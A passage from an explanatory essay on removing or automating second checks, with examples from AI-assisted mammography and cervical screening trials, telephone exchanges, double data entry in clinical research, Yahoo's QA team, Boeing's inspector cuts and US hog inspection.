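More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these never become dangerous. The rate of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. PRAIM did not yet have figures for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so it showed that radiologists found more cancers but not that they missed fewer.

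Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no human had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%, and recalls by 15%. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, because the AI group would have lost only the 20 cancers that radiologists found among 154,891 "normal" examinations.

This calculation is the closest the breast-screening studies come to testing the removal of human readers, but humans did read the examinations it covers. The count of twenty may also be too low. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert, and the tag may have made them less suspicious. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI classified as normal, nearly twice the rate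 in the AI group. The groups were not strictly comparable, and the difference is of borderline statistical significance. Even at the higher rate, the AI group would have had about 36 such cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after radiologists accepted an alert.

Other studies have looked at replacing the second reader entirely. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, which Eisemann and colleagues summarise, one radiologist plus AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from England's National Health Service (NHS). The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, but its specificity was slightly lower. These sensitivities are much lower than MASAI's, presumably in large part because the researchers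 followed the women for 39 months and so counted cancers that appeared long after the mammogram. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%.

Past mammograms can give only an approximate answer. If the AI flags a woman whom both radiologists cleared, the researchers have to guess what further tests would have found, because nobody recalled her at the time.

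Despite these results, radiologists have so far mostly used AI alongside existing checks. Vara says in *PRAIM* that 40% of Germany's screening centres use its software, but the German programme's guideline still required two radiologists when Eisemann and colleagues published their study. The NHS also still has two people read each mammogram, and it has begun a trial called EDITH to decide whether that should change. The trial will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, says the NHS will change its process only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the present system.

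ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) sets out the design. Chance decides which of three arrangements a clinic uses on a given day:

- two human readers, as now
- one human reader, followed by AI in place of the second
- AI first, then one human reader for low-risk images and two for high-risk ones

At least one person will read every image in all three groups, and human arbitrators will settle disagreements. In the third group, images with a very high AI score will always go to arbitration.

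EDITH's first results will cover cancers found and women recalled, before the interval cancers are known. An arrangement could do well on both measures by finding more harmless cancers while missing as many dangerous ones as before, so the later results will matter more. Recruitment may continue until November 2028, and the final analysis needs another screening round or more than three years of follow-up, so it may not come until late 2031. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

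### Cervical smears: a machine that made readers worse

In cervical screening, a machine can find the right place to look and still leave the reader less accurate. In England, a cytoscreener searched a whole slide of cervical cells under a microscope. If the slide seemed normal, screening staff gave all of it a rapid second review of about 90 seconds, and if it seemed abnormal, senior staff reviewed it. In *MAVARIC*, Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) tested machines that took over most of the first search.

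One machine selected 22 small areas of each slide, and the other selected 10. The cytoscreener looked at those areas and searched the whole slide only if something in them looked abnormal. The machines therefore replaced part of the first reading, whereas MASAI's software replaced second readings.

The trial used 72,837 samples, mostly from women having routine screening in Greater Manchester. The researchers randomly assigned about a third to manual reading only and the rest to both manual and machine-assisted reading. Staff did not know which of their slides would also go through the machine. If a slide's two results differed, the worse one determined the woman's care, so a miss by the machine-assisted reader would not by itself leave her untreated. Tissue samples showed which women had precancerous changes serious enough to need treatment.

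Machine-assisted reading found 8% fewer of these cases than manual reading. If manual reading finds 79% of them, as the researchers assumed, machine-assisted reading finds about 73%, a drop of 6.3 percentage points. The number of missed cases then rises from 21 to about 27 in every 100, an increase of 30%.

Cytoscreeners could read 60 to 80% more slides a day with the machines. But once the researchers included the price of the equipment, each case found cost £2,892 with the machine and £2,838 without it. They recommended against introducing the technology.

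In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the abnormal cells to the cytoscreeners, who failed to recognise them. Staff found the work more monotonous than searching the slide themselves, and seeing only a few isolated areas may give less context for judging whether a cell is abnormal. Whatever the reason, testing the machine's ability to locate abnormal cells would not have revealed the problem, because it arose when people read the areas the machine had selected.

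The machine did better when it made a decision by itself. One of the two systems could label slides as needing "no further review", so that a laboratory could file them unread. It gave this label to 22% of slides. These contained only 3.1% of the serious cases that the trial detected, or less than 1% counting only routine screening samples. Kitchener and colleagues thought this option deserved further consideration, perhaps with some rapid human review as a quality check. This analysis resembles the German calculation for mammograms tagged as normal. In both studies humans also read the slides or images, and neither count includes disease that both the humans and the machine missed.

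MAVARIC's result applies to the machines of its time. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) reports on a randomised trial at several centres that compared newer AI assistance with manual microscopy. Readers with AI assistance had higher sensitivity and similar specificity, and they worked much faster.

### Why screening could test the change first

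MAVARIC also shows the value of a randomised trial. Earlier studies had generally found that the machines increased detection of abnormalities. In one that Kitchener and colleagues cite, sensitivity for high-grade abnormalities was 85.3% with the machine and 65.7% without it. But many of these studies had used outdated systems, compared different kinds of slide, or failed to confirm diagnoses with tissue samples. If the NHS had relied on these studies, it might have bought machines that made its screening worse.

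American clinics bought the older mammography software before there was good evidence on it. By the time researchers had compared hundreds of thousands of examinations and found no benefit, the software was costing more than $400 million a year. Sweden's trial, by contrast, measured the effect of dropping second readers while half of the women still had them, which gave it a comparison group that newspapers never had.

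Screening programmes can also check readers' decisions against independent evidence, because biopsies and cancer registries eventually show which women had cancer. There is no comparable record of the false statements in a newspaper or the symptoms missing from a doctor's note.

The third difference is that MASAI's second readers moved to the examinations with the highest estimated risk, while newspapers mostly cut copy editing without estimating which stories were likely to contain mistakes. The old Times desk gave extra readings to front-page stories, but it chose them for their prominence. With a score that predicted factual errors or libel as well as MASAI's software predicts cancer, a much smaller desk could have caught most of what the full one caught.

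Such a score needs continual checking itself. When researchers ran Google's system on 9,266 current NHS cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they had to reset the threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious because the data had shifted. The software also changes faster than the evidence about it. By the time MASAI's interval cancer results appeared, the Norwegian researchers were testing a newer version of the AI. It gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but to no more of the interval cancers.

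## Errors prevented by design: telephone supervisors and punched-card verifiers

Connecting a telephone call or copying a number takes much less judgment than reading a mammogram, so engineers could often prevent mistakes instead of building machines to detect them. Error-proofing, which critics of factory inspection also recommend, means changing a process so that a likely mistake cannot occur or does no harm. Telephone companies did this when callers began dialling for themselves, and data offices did some of it when computers began to flag impossible entries. The checkers in both places lost their jobs partly because there were fewer errors to catch. But some errors remained, and dialling created a few new ones.

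### Watching the operators

In a manual exchange, a lamp lit on the switchboard when a caller lifted the receiver. An operator plugged a cord into the socket it marked, asked for the number and made the connection, often by passing the request to a second operator. She could mishear the number, choose the wrong socket, report that a free line was busy, or cut off people who were still talking.

Supervisors oversaw the operators at the switchboard, monitors listened in on them, and observation clerks recorded how well the operators handled a sample of calls. By one estimate from around 1912, a manual exchange for 3,500 lines in Omaha would have needed 44 operators, three monitors, two supervisors and an observation clerk. The monitors, supervisors and clerk would together have accounted for about 17% of staff costs.

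San Francisco's exchanges had one supervisor for every eight or ten operators. When everything was straightforward, the company expected an operator to handle 275 calls an hour, or about half as many if every call needed a second operator. Even at the slower pace, a supervisor was responsible for a new call about every three seconds, so she could not check each connection before the caller started talking, the way a proofreader checked each proof before the paper went to press. Supervisors must have reduced errors mainly by correcting operators' habits, which lowers the number of errors made rather than raising the share caught.

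In San Francisco, the rate of errors such as wrong numbers, premature cut-offs and false busy reports fell from over 5% at the beginning of 1910 to 2.1% at the end. Exchanges that people thought gave fair service had error rates as high as 10%. San Franciscans made about 423,000 local calls a day, so if the percentages refer to calls, daily errors fell from about 21,000 to 9,000.

Growing experience is an unlikely explanation, because 499 operators resigned that year from a workforce of about 1,130, and new operators needed only about three weeks' training. The managers had set out to reduce errors, and closer supervision may well have helped. But it is unclear exactly what they changed, or whether they counted errors the same way all year.

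In one month, the company received only 16 written complaints from customers, who had 78,000 telephones, although at an error rate of 2.1% its operators would have made more than 250,000 errors. Most callers who reached a wrong number presumably just asked again, so letters of complaint were an even poorer measure of errors than newspapers' published corrections.

The best-known claim about operators' accuracy comes from an advertisement by the Bell Telephone System (1934), which ran most American telephone service. The company said that more than 99% of calls were "handled without error" and that operators' mistakes had fallen by a third since 1929. It did not explain in the advertisement how it counted mistakes. If the figure refers to the number of mistakes rather than the rate, part of the fall could reflect the spread of dial telephones, which left operators with fewer calls to connect.

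### Why the machines took so long

Almon Strowger invented mechanical telephone switching in 1889. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) explains why AT&T, the Bell System's parent company, took almost a century to finish adopting it. The company tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it gave no better service than operators and saved little money. AT&T began testing and studying the equipment almost continuously in 1907, but machines took another decade to match operators on connection times and error rates.

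In 1917 AT&T began advising its subsidiaries to install the machines in large cities with several exchanges. Accuracy was one consideration, along with speed, cost, customers' opinions and the difficulty of hiring enough operators. The company's engineers expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators.

Manual service was also harder to run accurately in large cities. A network of 45,000 telephones has more than a billion possible pairs of subscribers. As a network grew, operators had to learn more exchange names and route calls through more switchboards. Matching operators' accuracy in 1917 was therefore easier than matching the accuracy they would have achieved in a small town, where each call was simpler.

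AT&T compared error rates before it replaced its operators, which most newspapers did not do before closing their copy desks. Even if the switching equipment matched the operators' accuracy in a test, that would not show how many calls went wrong once the public had to dial.

The new equipment also required changes beyond the switchboard. Callers in large cities had been asking for an exchange by name, followed by a four-digit number, but a dial with only numbers could not send a name. AT&T therefore printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross describe this as one of the most important and least obvious changes. The company also had to issue new telephones, numbers and directories, and it used newspapers, radio announcements, film previews and demonstrations to teach people to dial.

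Operators also helped callers who didn't know how to reach someone, timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. A machine that only connected calls would have left this work undone, so the company had to find other ways to do it. Operators disappeared gradually, and AT&T's last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, was not converted until 1978.

### How the exchange dealt with misdialling

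*Human Errors and the Dial Telephone* (Adam, 1928) describes what engineers did about the mistakes callers were likely to make. Adam worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and the article covers the panel system, one of the company's two main types of automatic exchange.

A telephone dial sends each digit by briefly breaking the electrical circuit as it returns to rest, once for 1, twice for 2, and so on up to ten times for 0. At the exchange, a device called a sender counts the breaks and records the digits, much as an operator would remember a spoken number.

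A caller who dropped the telephone just after lifting the receiver could accidentally break the circuit once. The sender would then record a 1, and every later digit would be in the wrong place. To prevent this, engineers designed the sender to treat an initial 1 as the start of the next digit. If the caller then dialled 5, the sender ignored the first of the five breaks and added the other four to the 1 it had already recorded, making 5.

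Callers could also confuse the letter O with the number zero. The letters M, N and O were all at position 6 on the dial, so the code for the Monument exchange (M-O-N) was 666. Someone who dialled zero instead of the letter O would send 606, with ten breaks for the second digit instead of six. Engineers therefore made the sender treat six and ten breaks as the same within an exchange code, so a caller could dial 666, 606, 660 or 600 and still reach Monument.

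This did not work for the first letter of a name, because dialling zero first called the operator. Someone who dialled zero for an exchange beginning with O would reach an operator, who could help. The caller still lost some time but did not reach a stranger.

These corrections were possible because exchange names could not produce every three-digit code. Only the digits 2 to 9 had letters, so three letters could produce 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 of the 1,000 possible codes. A zero or a 1 in the first three digits was therefore either a mistake or, in the case of an initial zero, a call to the operator. The sender could reinterpret it without misdirecting anyone who had dialled correctly. If a caller dialled 5 instead of 6, however, the result could be the code of another exchange, and the sender could not detect the error. In the last four digits, any digit from 0 to 9 could be correct, so a slip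 there would usually go through unless nobody had that number.

Dialling broke the circuit, and so did hanging up, so someone who idly spun the dial while talking could have ended the call. To prevent this, the exchange disconnected a call only if a break lasted more than a quarter of a second. The delay also protected callers who lost count of the zeros at the end of a number and dialled one too many. The engineers would have liked a longer delay, but because the equipment varied, it might have held up people who had hung up and wanted to make another call.

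Several of these safeguards dealt with problems an operator would not have had. An operator who heard "Monument" had no reason to confuse the letter O with a zero. She also knew that a rapidly flashing lamp meant a caller wanted her attention, not that the call was over. The engineers had to find these cases one by one and design a safeguard for each. Adam wrote that they wanted to ensure "no likely mistake" in dialling would inconvenience the caller. That aim left out unlikely mistakes and any the engineers did not think of.

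### Callers as their own operators

Adam does not report how often callers made these mistakes or how many the safeguards corrected. There also seems to be no published count of wrong connections at the same exchange before and after it switched to dialling. So the main evidence that error-proofing worked is that the designs make sense and that telephone companies kept using automatic exchanges, which they also had financial reasons to do.

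A fair comparison must include callers' mistakes. Suppose operators at a manual exchange connect 2 calls in every 100 to the wrong number. After the exchange converts to dialling, the equipment misdirects 0.5 calls in 100 and callers misdial another 2.5. The telephone company's error rate has fallen by three-quarters, but people reach the wrong number 50% more often. If the Bell System's 1934 figure left out misdialled calls, it could have improved while the service got worse.

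The real numbers may have been much more favourable. Dialling eliminated mishearing, since nobody had to repeat a number aloud, and a caller who misread the directory would have reached the wrong person under either system. But callers had no supervisor to correct their habits and less practice than operators, who made hundreds of connections a day.

Like the loss of medical transcriptionists, the change gave a trained employee's work back to the person who wanted it done. But unlike a doctor who had signed a faulty note, a caller usually discovered a mistake within seconds, when a stranger answered, and could dial again. Even if callers made more mistakes than operators, most of those mistakes probably did little damage.

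Supervisors, monitors and observation clerks had little left to do at an exchange without operators. Around 1912, an automatic exchange in Omaha with 3,500 lines had an office staff of 11, including technicians, two information clerks and a complaint clerk, but nobody who checked individual connections. Telephone companies could save on supervisors' wages without losing the benefit of supervision, because the errors that supervisors had worked to reduce mostly disappeared along with the operators. Newspapers that dismissed their copy editors, by contrast, kept the reporters, who went on making the same mistakes.

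### Typing everything twice

Punched-card offices could not stop typists from hitting the wrong key, so they employed verifiers. A verifier placed a punched card in a machine and retyped its contents from the original document. The machine compared each keystroke with the holes in the card and signalled when they differed. Because this comparison was exact, as it is when software checks a mathematical proof, the verifier only had to type the entry correctly and did not need to spot the error herself.

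This was close to an independent check, because the verifier worked from the document instead of reading the first typist's entries. But both typists could still make the same mistake. If a clerk had written a 1 that looked like a 7, both might type 7. If the clerk had written the wrong date, both would copy it, just as Hyde's proofreader would have approved a proof that matched a mistaken manuscript.

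Clinical researchers used the same method, which they call double entry, to copy patients' answers and test results from paper forms into databases. *Quality of Data Entry Using Single Entry, Double Entry and Automated Forms* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012) describes it as the gold standard, but laborious. Researchers have measured the error rates of this and other methods many times.

*Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. *Data Accuracy in Medical Record Abstraction* (Nahm, 2010) had already analysed the same body of research, separating single entry with on-screen checks from single entry without them. An on-screen check is a software rule that flags a suspect entry, such as an age of 340, as someone types it. The table gives errors per 10,000 fields, where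 a field is one item of data, such as a date of birth.

| Method | Garza and colleagues, pooled rate | Nahm, mean | Nahm, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single entry, all studies | 29 | 76 | 26 |
| Single entry, no on-screen checks | not given | 158 | 52 |
| Single entry, with on-screen checks | not given | 23 | 22 |
| Double entry | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Optical scanning of forms | 74 | 219 | 81 |
| Finding data in medical records | 657 | 960 | 647 |

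By Garza and colleagues' figures, double entry leaves about half as many errors as single entry, which is a surprisingly small improvement. If two typists each get 29 fields in 10,000 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, both should get the same field wrong only about once in 120,000 fields. The pooled error rate for double entry is about one in 700 fields, roughly 170 times as high.

In double entry, both typists can misread the same handwriting, which probably explains part of this gap. The third person who settles their disagreements can also choose the wrong version. But the figures for single and double entry mostly come from different studies, which used different forms and counted errors differently. Only eight of the papers included a comparison group. Teams may also have used double entry for data that was harder to copy, which would make the method look less effective than it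 is.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, avoided many of these problems by randomly assigning 195 undergraduates to single entry, double entry or visual checking. In visual checking, people compare the typed data with the original by eye. Each student entered 30 data sheets. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than single entry.

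The students who checked by eye could see the typed answer, like the second nurse in a primed check, while double entry makes a person enter the answer again before the computer compares the two versions. The students apparently made both entries themselves, so it seems a self-check can work very well for copying if the person redoes the work without looking at the first attempt.

The remaining errors spoiled some of the analysis. Two-thirds of the students who used visual checking got the wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a questionnaire's items measure the same thing. Some values were off by more than 0.40 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

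### When the software does the checking

In most newer clinical studies, staff at each clinic enter the data once, through a website with on-screen checks, instead of sending paper forms to a central office for two people to type. In Nahm's figures, single entry with on-screen checks is nearly as accurate as double entry, with an average of 23 errors per 10,000 fields compared with 16. Single entry without the checks averaged 158.

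A few very poor results inflate that last number, including two studies without on-screen checks that reported 550 and 650 errors per 10,000 fields. The medians, 52 without the checks and 22 with them, are a better guide and suggest that the checks remove a little over half of the errors. But this is only an association from a small number of studies. Teams that programmed on-screen checks may have been more careful in other ways, and some studies in the group without checks may have used them but not mentioned it.

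On-screen checks cannot do everything a verifier did. If a typist entered 34 instead of 43 for a patient's age, a verifier would almost certainly catch the error, but software that only looks for impossible values would accept it because 34 is a plausible age, just as a misdialed number can be someone else's telephone number. Nahm suggests that clinic staff make up for this because they are close to the source of the data. If a form shows an unlikely blood pressure, they can check the patient's record, while a typist at a central office could only copy what was on the form.

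The timing of a check also affects its cost. Some studies check data in batches after entry, then send the clinic a query about each suspicious value. Nahm cites costs of $35 to $100 per query in studies that used paper forms. An on-screen check flags the value while the person entering it still has the form at hand. But if warnings appear too often, people start to dismiss them without reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. This may make such checks impractical in hospitals' own record systems, where doctors already receive many clinical warnings.

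Software can also select which entries a person should recheck, much as MASAI's software selected which mammograms needed a second reader. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact on data entry reliability*, a 2008 study, compared electronic checks with rechecking questionnaires at random. For patients' ages, the random check found one mistake in 800 questionnaires, while the electronic check found 11 among 416. For the number of children, the random check found nine in 800 and the electronic check found 12 among 223. For age at marriage, the electronic check raised many false alarms, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

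Electronic checks therefore make better use of a reviewer's time, at least for some questions. But a random sample is still useful because it can reveal errors that the software has no rule for. An office that rechecked only flagged entries would not know how many plausible mistakes it was missing.

Replacing the typist with a machine was less successful. Optical scanning, in which software reads marks or handwriting from a form, had a pooled error rate of 74 per 10,000 fields, more than twice the rate for single entry. Rates ranged from 2 to 358, so scanning could be more accurate than a typist or much less accurate. Nahm found that scanners were most accurate with tick boxes, less so with numbers, and least with free text. Replacing a blank line with tick boxes should therefore reduce scanning errors, but only for questions whose possible answers are known in advance.

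### Errors that come before the typing

In many clinical studies, someone first has to find the data in patients' medical records, a task called abstraction. A record may give several blood pressures from the same day, or describe a symptom without naming the diagnosis, so the person has to decide what belongs on the form. Garza and colleagues found a pooled error rate for abstraction of 657 per 10,000 fields, more than 20 times the rate for single entry.

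This puts the loss of the second typist in perspective. Suppose a study abstracts 10,000 items onto paper forms and then has one person type them. If errors occur at the pooled rates, it ends up with about 657 from abstraction and 29 from typing. A second typist would remove about 15 of these 686 errors, or 2%. Someone who repeated the abstraction for even a tenth of the records could easily remove more, if they caught half the errors they came across. (Some of the abstraction figures already include typing errors, but too few to change the conclusion.)

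Research teams may have concentrated on typing partly because it was easier to check. A machine can compare two typed versions of a form, while a disagreement between two people who have read the same medical record may take an expert to resolve. Nahm points out that clinical studies often compare a sample of their data with the original records but do not usually calculate an error rate from it. Rereading the record is the only way to detect an abstraction error that looks plausible, but it will not reveal a mistake in the record itself.

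## Whether producers take more care once inspectors are gone

Telephone engineers and data offices prevented errors by changing the equipment. Some managers think that removing the inspector can prevent errors without any such change, because people take less care when they know that someone else will catch their mistakes. If they are right, an employer who dismissed the inspector would lose a check but gain more careful workers, and might end up with fewer uncaught errors and a smaller wage bill.

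For this to work, four things have to be true:

- Workers currently take less care because they expect a later check.
- They know when the check has gone, and they have some reason to mind if an error escapes.
- The errors are of a kind that more care would prevent.
- The extra care prevents at least as many errors as the inspector used to catch, and errors at least as serious.

The first premise, that producers take less care when someone else checks their work, is plausible. Nurses in the 2026 trial of medication checks made less effort in pairs than alone, though they were checking medicines, not producing work for others to check. Hyde and Foisie may even have encouraged reporters to make less effort, since both expected the copyreader to take the blame for a blunder. But if reporters were careless for that reason, a newspaper could have kept its copyreaders and blamed the reporters as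 well. An inspector who sends each mistake back to the person who made it gives that person a reason to take care, and still catches the mistakes they make.

The third premise often fails when authors check their own writing. Momenin and colleagues found that radiologists let more errors through after their transcriptionists left, so any extra care they took was not nearly enough to make up for the lost checking.

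### What Deming recommended

The classic argument for cutting inspection comes from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese executives from 1950. According to the University of Texas at Arlington's *Deming’s 14 Points*, he summarised his teaching in a 1986 book, *Out of the Crisis*. In the third of his 14 points, as worded in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, he tells managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and to remove the need for mass inspection by building quality into the product from the start.

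In his third point, Deming tells managers to improve the process until mass inspection is no longer necessary, so a manager who dismisses the inspectors and then waits for quality to improve has the order backwards. This is a different argument from the claim that inspectors make workers careless.

Deming wanted to replace mass inspection with process control through statistical techniques, according to Iowa State University's *Deming's 14 Points*. In a bolt factory, workers might measure a few bolts every hour and plot the diameters on a chart, with limits calculated from the machine's normal variation. If a measurement falls outside the limits, they stop and look for the cause before the machine makes a whole batch of bad bolts. The factory still measures its bolts, but to find out why defects occur rather than to sort good bolts from bad ones.

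Most of the other points are also instructions to managers, such as training workers properly, no longer choosing suppliers on price alone, and dropping zero-defect slogans aimed at workers. Deming thought most defects came from the system, which workers had little power to change, so he presumably would not have expected much from NPR's campaign to halve its mistakes.

### How far errors must fall

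The escape formula shows how much improvement an employer needs. With an inspector, N(1 − d1)(1 − d2) errors escape. Without one, if the workers' self-checks are as good as before but they now make N′ errors, N′(1 − d1) escape. The two are equal when

N′ = N(1 − d2)

Workers' errors therefore have to fall by the share the inspector used to catch. If the inspector caught 80% of the errors that reached inspection, workers who used to make 100 errors must now make no more than 20 for the same number to get through, unless they also get better at catching their own.

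A bad inspector is much easier to do without than a good one. If a check catches only 5% of the remaining errors, as may happen when a second nurse just confirms what the first one said, workers can replace it by making 5% fewer errors. If it catches 95%, they would have to make one-twentieth as many. An inspector who introduces some errors is also easier to replace. But unless the workers improve, removing the inspector reduces errors only if the inspector was adding more than he or she removed.

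### Yahoo's testers

The best-known claim that errors fell after the checkers left comes from Yahoo. *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net* (Perry, 2015), an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, describes Warp Drive, a programme in which Yahoo replaced large batch releases with continuous delivery, where engineers release each change as soon as it is ready, and eliminated its separate quality assurance team. Yahoo made small changes in 2013 and larger ones from mid-2014 to early 2015. Engineers could no longer hand finished code to someone else to check, so a serious mistake could shut down a service that customers were using.

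Perry interviewed Amotz Maimon, Yahoo's chief architect, and Jay Rossiter, a senior vice president. They reported fewer errors and much faster development. Rossiter said the change had "caused a paradigm shift in how engineers thought about problems".

*Whence QA?* (2016), a blog post about the article, explains how this might work. If a failure at 2 a.m. wakes the person who wrote the code, that person will make very sure that the code works. The executives' other explanation, according to Perry in *No More QA*, was that human checkers "add so much human error into the chain" that a company does better without them, even if it sometimes fails. The *Post* editors made the same complaint about copyreaders, and it could be true even if the engineers took no more care than before. But a tester who only reports bugs has few opportunities to create new ones, so perhaps the executives were thinking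 of manual steps in releasing the software, where a person can easily make a mistake.

Perry's summary gives no error counts from before or after the change and doesn't specify whether an "error" was a fault in the code, a fault that someone had reported, or a failure of the service. This matters because a company that removes its testers will find fewer errors. Bennett, a software developer, made this objection, and CIOReview attributes a similar one to companies that had kept their testers.

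Suppose, using invented numbers, that Yahoo's engineers had been making 100 errors a month. The testers found 80, and customers reported half of the 20 that reached them, so the company recorded 90. After the testers left, the engineers took more care and made only 60 errors, but all 60 reached customers, who again reported half. The company would then record 30 errors, down from 90, while customers ran into three times as many as before. The executives could therefore have been right that the engineers took more care and that the count fell, even though the service got worse. If Yahoo was counting outages, which are hard to overlook, its evidence is much better.

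Continuous delivery could also have reduced errors even if the testers had stayed. When a service fails just after a small change, the engineer has only a few lines of code to search, whereas a batch release may contain months of work by many people. Some of the checking probably also continued in another form. Bennett points out that engineers can write an automated check for any error they can think of, and TechBeacon's *The future of software testing* argues that testing remains even when the testers' jobs disappear. But automated checks don't catch errors the engineer didn't think of, which are the ones a separate tester is most useful for.

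Yahoo's result is therefore believable but poorly documented. It comes from two executives describing a change in their own company, and it is impossible to tell how much of any improvement came from engineers taking more care.

### Boeing's quality inspectors

Boeing's plan looked more like Deming's. In November 2018 the company told the Machinists union about a programme it called Quality Transformation. According to the Herald's *Boeing revamps quality control*, Boeing was redesigning parts to make them easier to build correctly, changing the order of assembly and giving mechanics better tools. One tool halved the work in an intricate job where the 787's wing joins the fuselage. Boeing considered the tool so accurate that nobody needed to inspect the result.

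Boeing also told the union it would eliminate thousands of quality checks. GeekWire reported that Boeing had more than 3,000 quality inspectors and expected the plan to affect 451 jobs in 2019 and perhaps a similar number in 2020. Gates (2019), in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts*, put the total at up to 900, nearly 30% of the inspectors. About half of the affected inspectors would move to other jobs in 2019 and the rest in 2020, according to The Hill's *Despite 737 scrutiny, Boeing pushing ahead with plan to replace inspectors*.

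The union objected that the plan put a heavier burden on mechanics, who would have to vouch for their own work, and removed "the second set of eyes on thousands of work packages". Inspectors also pointed to a recent quality audit that had missed one of its targets. Boeing replied that its monitoring had identified problems, as it was supposed to. This is a fair defence of the monitoring, but it doesn't justify the timing of the cuts. On Deming's advice, a company whose process misses a target should fix the process before it stops inspecting the output.

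Boeing later restored some of the inspections for specific packages of work and recalled many of the inspectors it had laid off, according to IAM, the Machinists union. The union credits its own representatives and has an interest in describing the inspections as critical. But the reinstatements suggest that Boeing had cut some checks too early, since a company doesn't usually rehire inspectors whose work it still considers unnecessary. They don't show how many defects went undetected in the meantime.

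IAM also reports that mechanics often did not know that the inspections had stopped and had not received the training they needed for their new responsibilities. If so, Boeing could not have gained much from increased care on those jobs, because a mechanic who still expects an inspector has no more reason to be careful than before. This might not matter where a precise tool had made errors unlikely, but it was a serious problem where Boeing was relying on the mechanic to catch errors and the mechanic was still relying on an inspector.

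### What the door-plug accident shows

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet, soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Investigators did not blame the accident on Boeing's inspection cuts.

According to a summary of the final report by AvGeekery, an aviation website, workers at Boeing opened the door plug on September 18, 2023, to repair some rivets, which meant removing the four bolts that held it in place. Workers closed it the next day without putting the bolts back. Boeing's rules required a record of the removal, but nobody made one. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, a statement by the US accident investigators, adds that only certain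 technicians should have opened or closed such plugs, and none of them were at work when this one was closed. Because there was no record, no quality inspector checked the plug.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause of the Alaska Airlines door plug blowout was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the process for removing parts (AirlineRatings, *Boeing Blasted in Scathing Report Over Alaska Airlines Door Blowout*, 2025). It also named inadequate oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration as a contributing factor (AVweb, *NTSB Cites Boeing, FAA Shortcomings In Alaska Door Plug Final Report*). The NTSB did not blame the plan to reduce the number of inspectors in either finding.

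The missing inspection mattered, but Boeing had not abolished it. Inspectors relied on the people doing the work to record it, so the failure to record this job also meant that it was not inspected. More inspectors would not have helped if they had all been waiting for the same record. An inspector who checked the area regardless of what had been logged might have noticed that the bolts were missing. The accident is therefore weak evidence on whether the cuts made other defects more common.

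The door plug case counts against the idea that high stakes are enough to make people careful. Everyone who builds airliners knows that a missing part can kill people. But nobody put the bolts back, and the mistake was discovered only three and a half months later, when the plug blew out in flight.

### Hog inspection

American law requires government inspectors to examine every hog carcass sold for food. In 1997 the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, began a pilot that gave some of the preparatory work to the companies. Five hog plants and 25 poultry plants took part. According to FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System (NSIS)* (2026), plant employees sorted the live animals before the government inspection, sorted the carcasses afterwards, trimmed off contamination, and identified diseased parts for removal.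 A government inspector still looked at every carcass, but fewer inspectors worked on the line, and the line could run faster.

This change was less drastic than Yahoo's. The plants hired or assigned sorters to do some of the checking, and government inspectors still had the final say. But the sorters worked for the company selling the meat, and removing many carcasses cost it money.

The department's inspector general, who audits its agencies, reviewed hog inspection in May 2013. The report harshly criticized FSIS for running the pilot for 15 years without properly assessing whether it improved food safety at the hog plants, which was one of the pilot's main goals. The Washington Examiner's *BBQ warning* reproduces that passage. Three of the ten plants with the most citations between fiscal years 2008 and 2011 were in the pilot. Meat+Poultry reports that one of them had the most citations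 of any plant, nearly 50% more than the next. Inspectors wrote 44,128 citations at 616 hog plants over those years, according to Food Safety News, and only five of those plants were in the pilot.

Those figures are totals, not rates. The pilot plants were large, and FSIS says they received more food-safety checks away from the line than conventional plants did. A plant with twice as many checks can have more citations even if it breaks the rules less often.

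The inspector general also found problems with ordinary government inspection. At 8 of the 30 plants the auditors visited, inspectors did not always examine the internal organs as required, or did not act when plants broke the rules, according to beSpacific's *Food Safety and Inspection Service*. In the formula's terms, the inspectors' detection rate was probably lower than FSIS had assumed. Plant employees would then have had less to make up for, but nobody had measured how much less.

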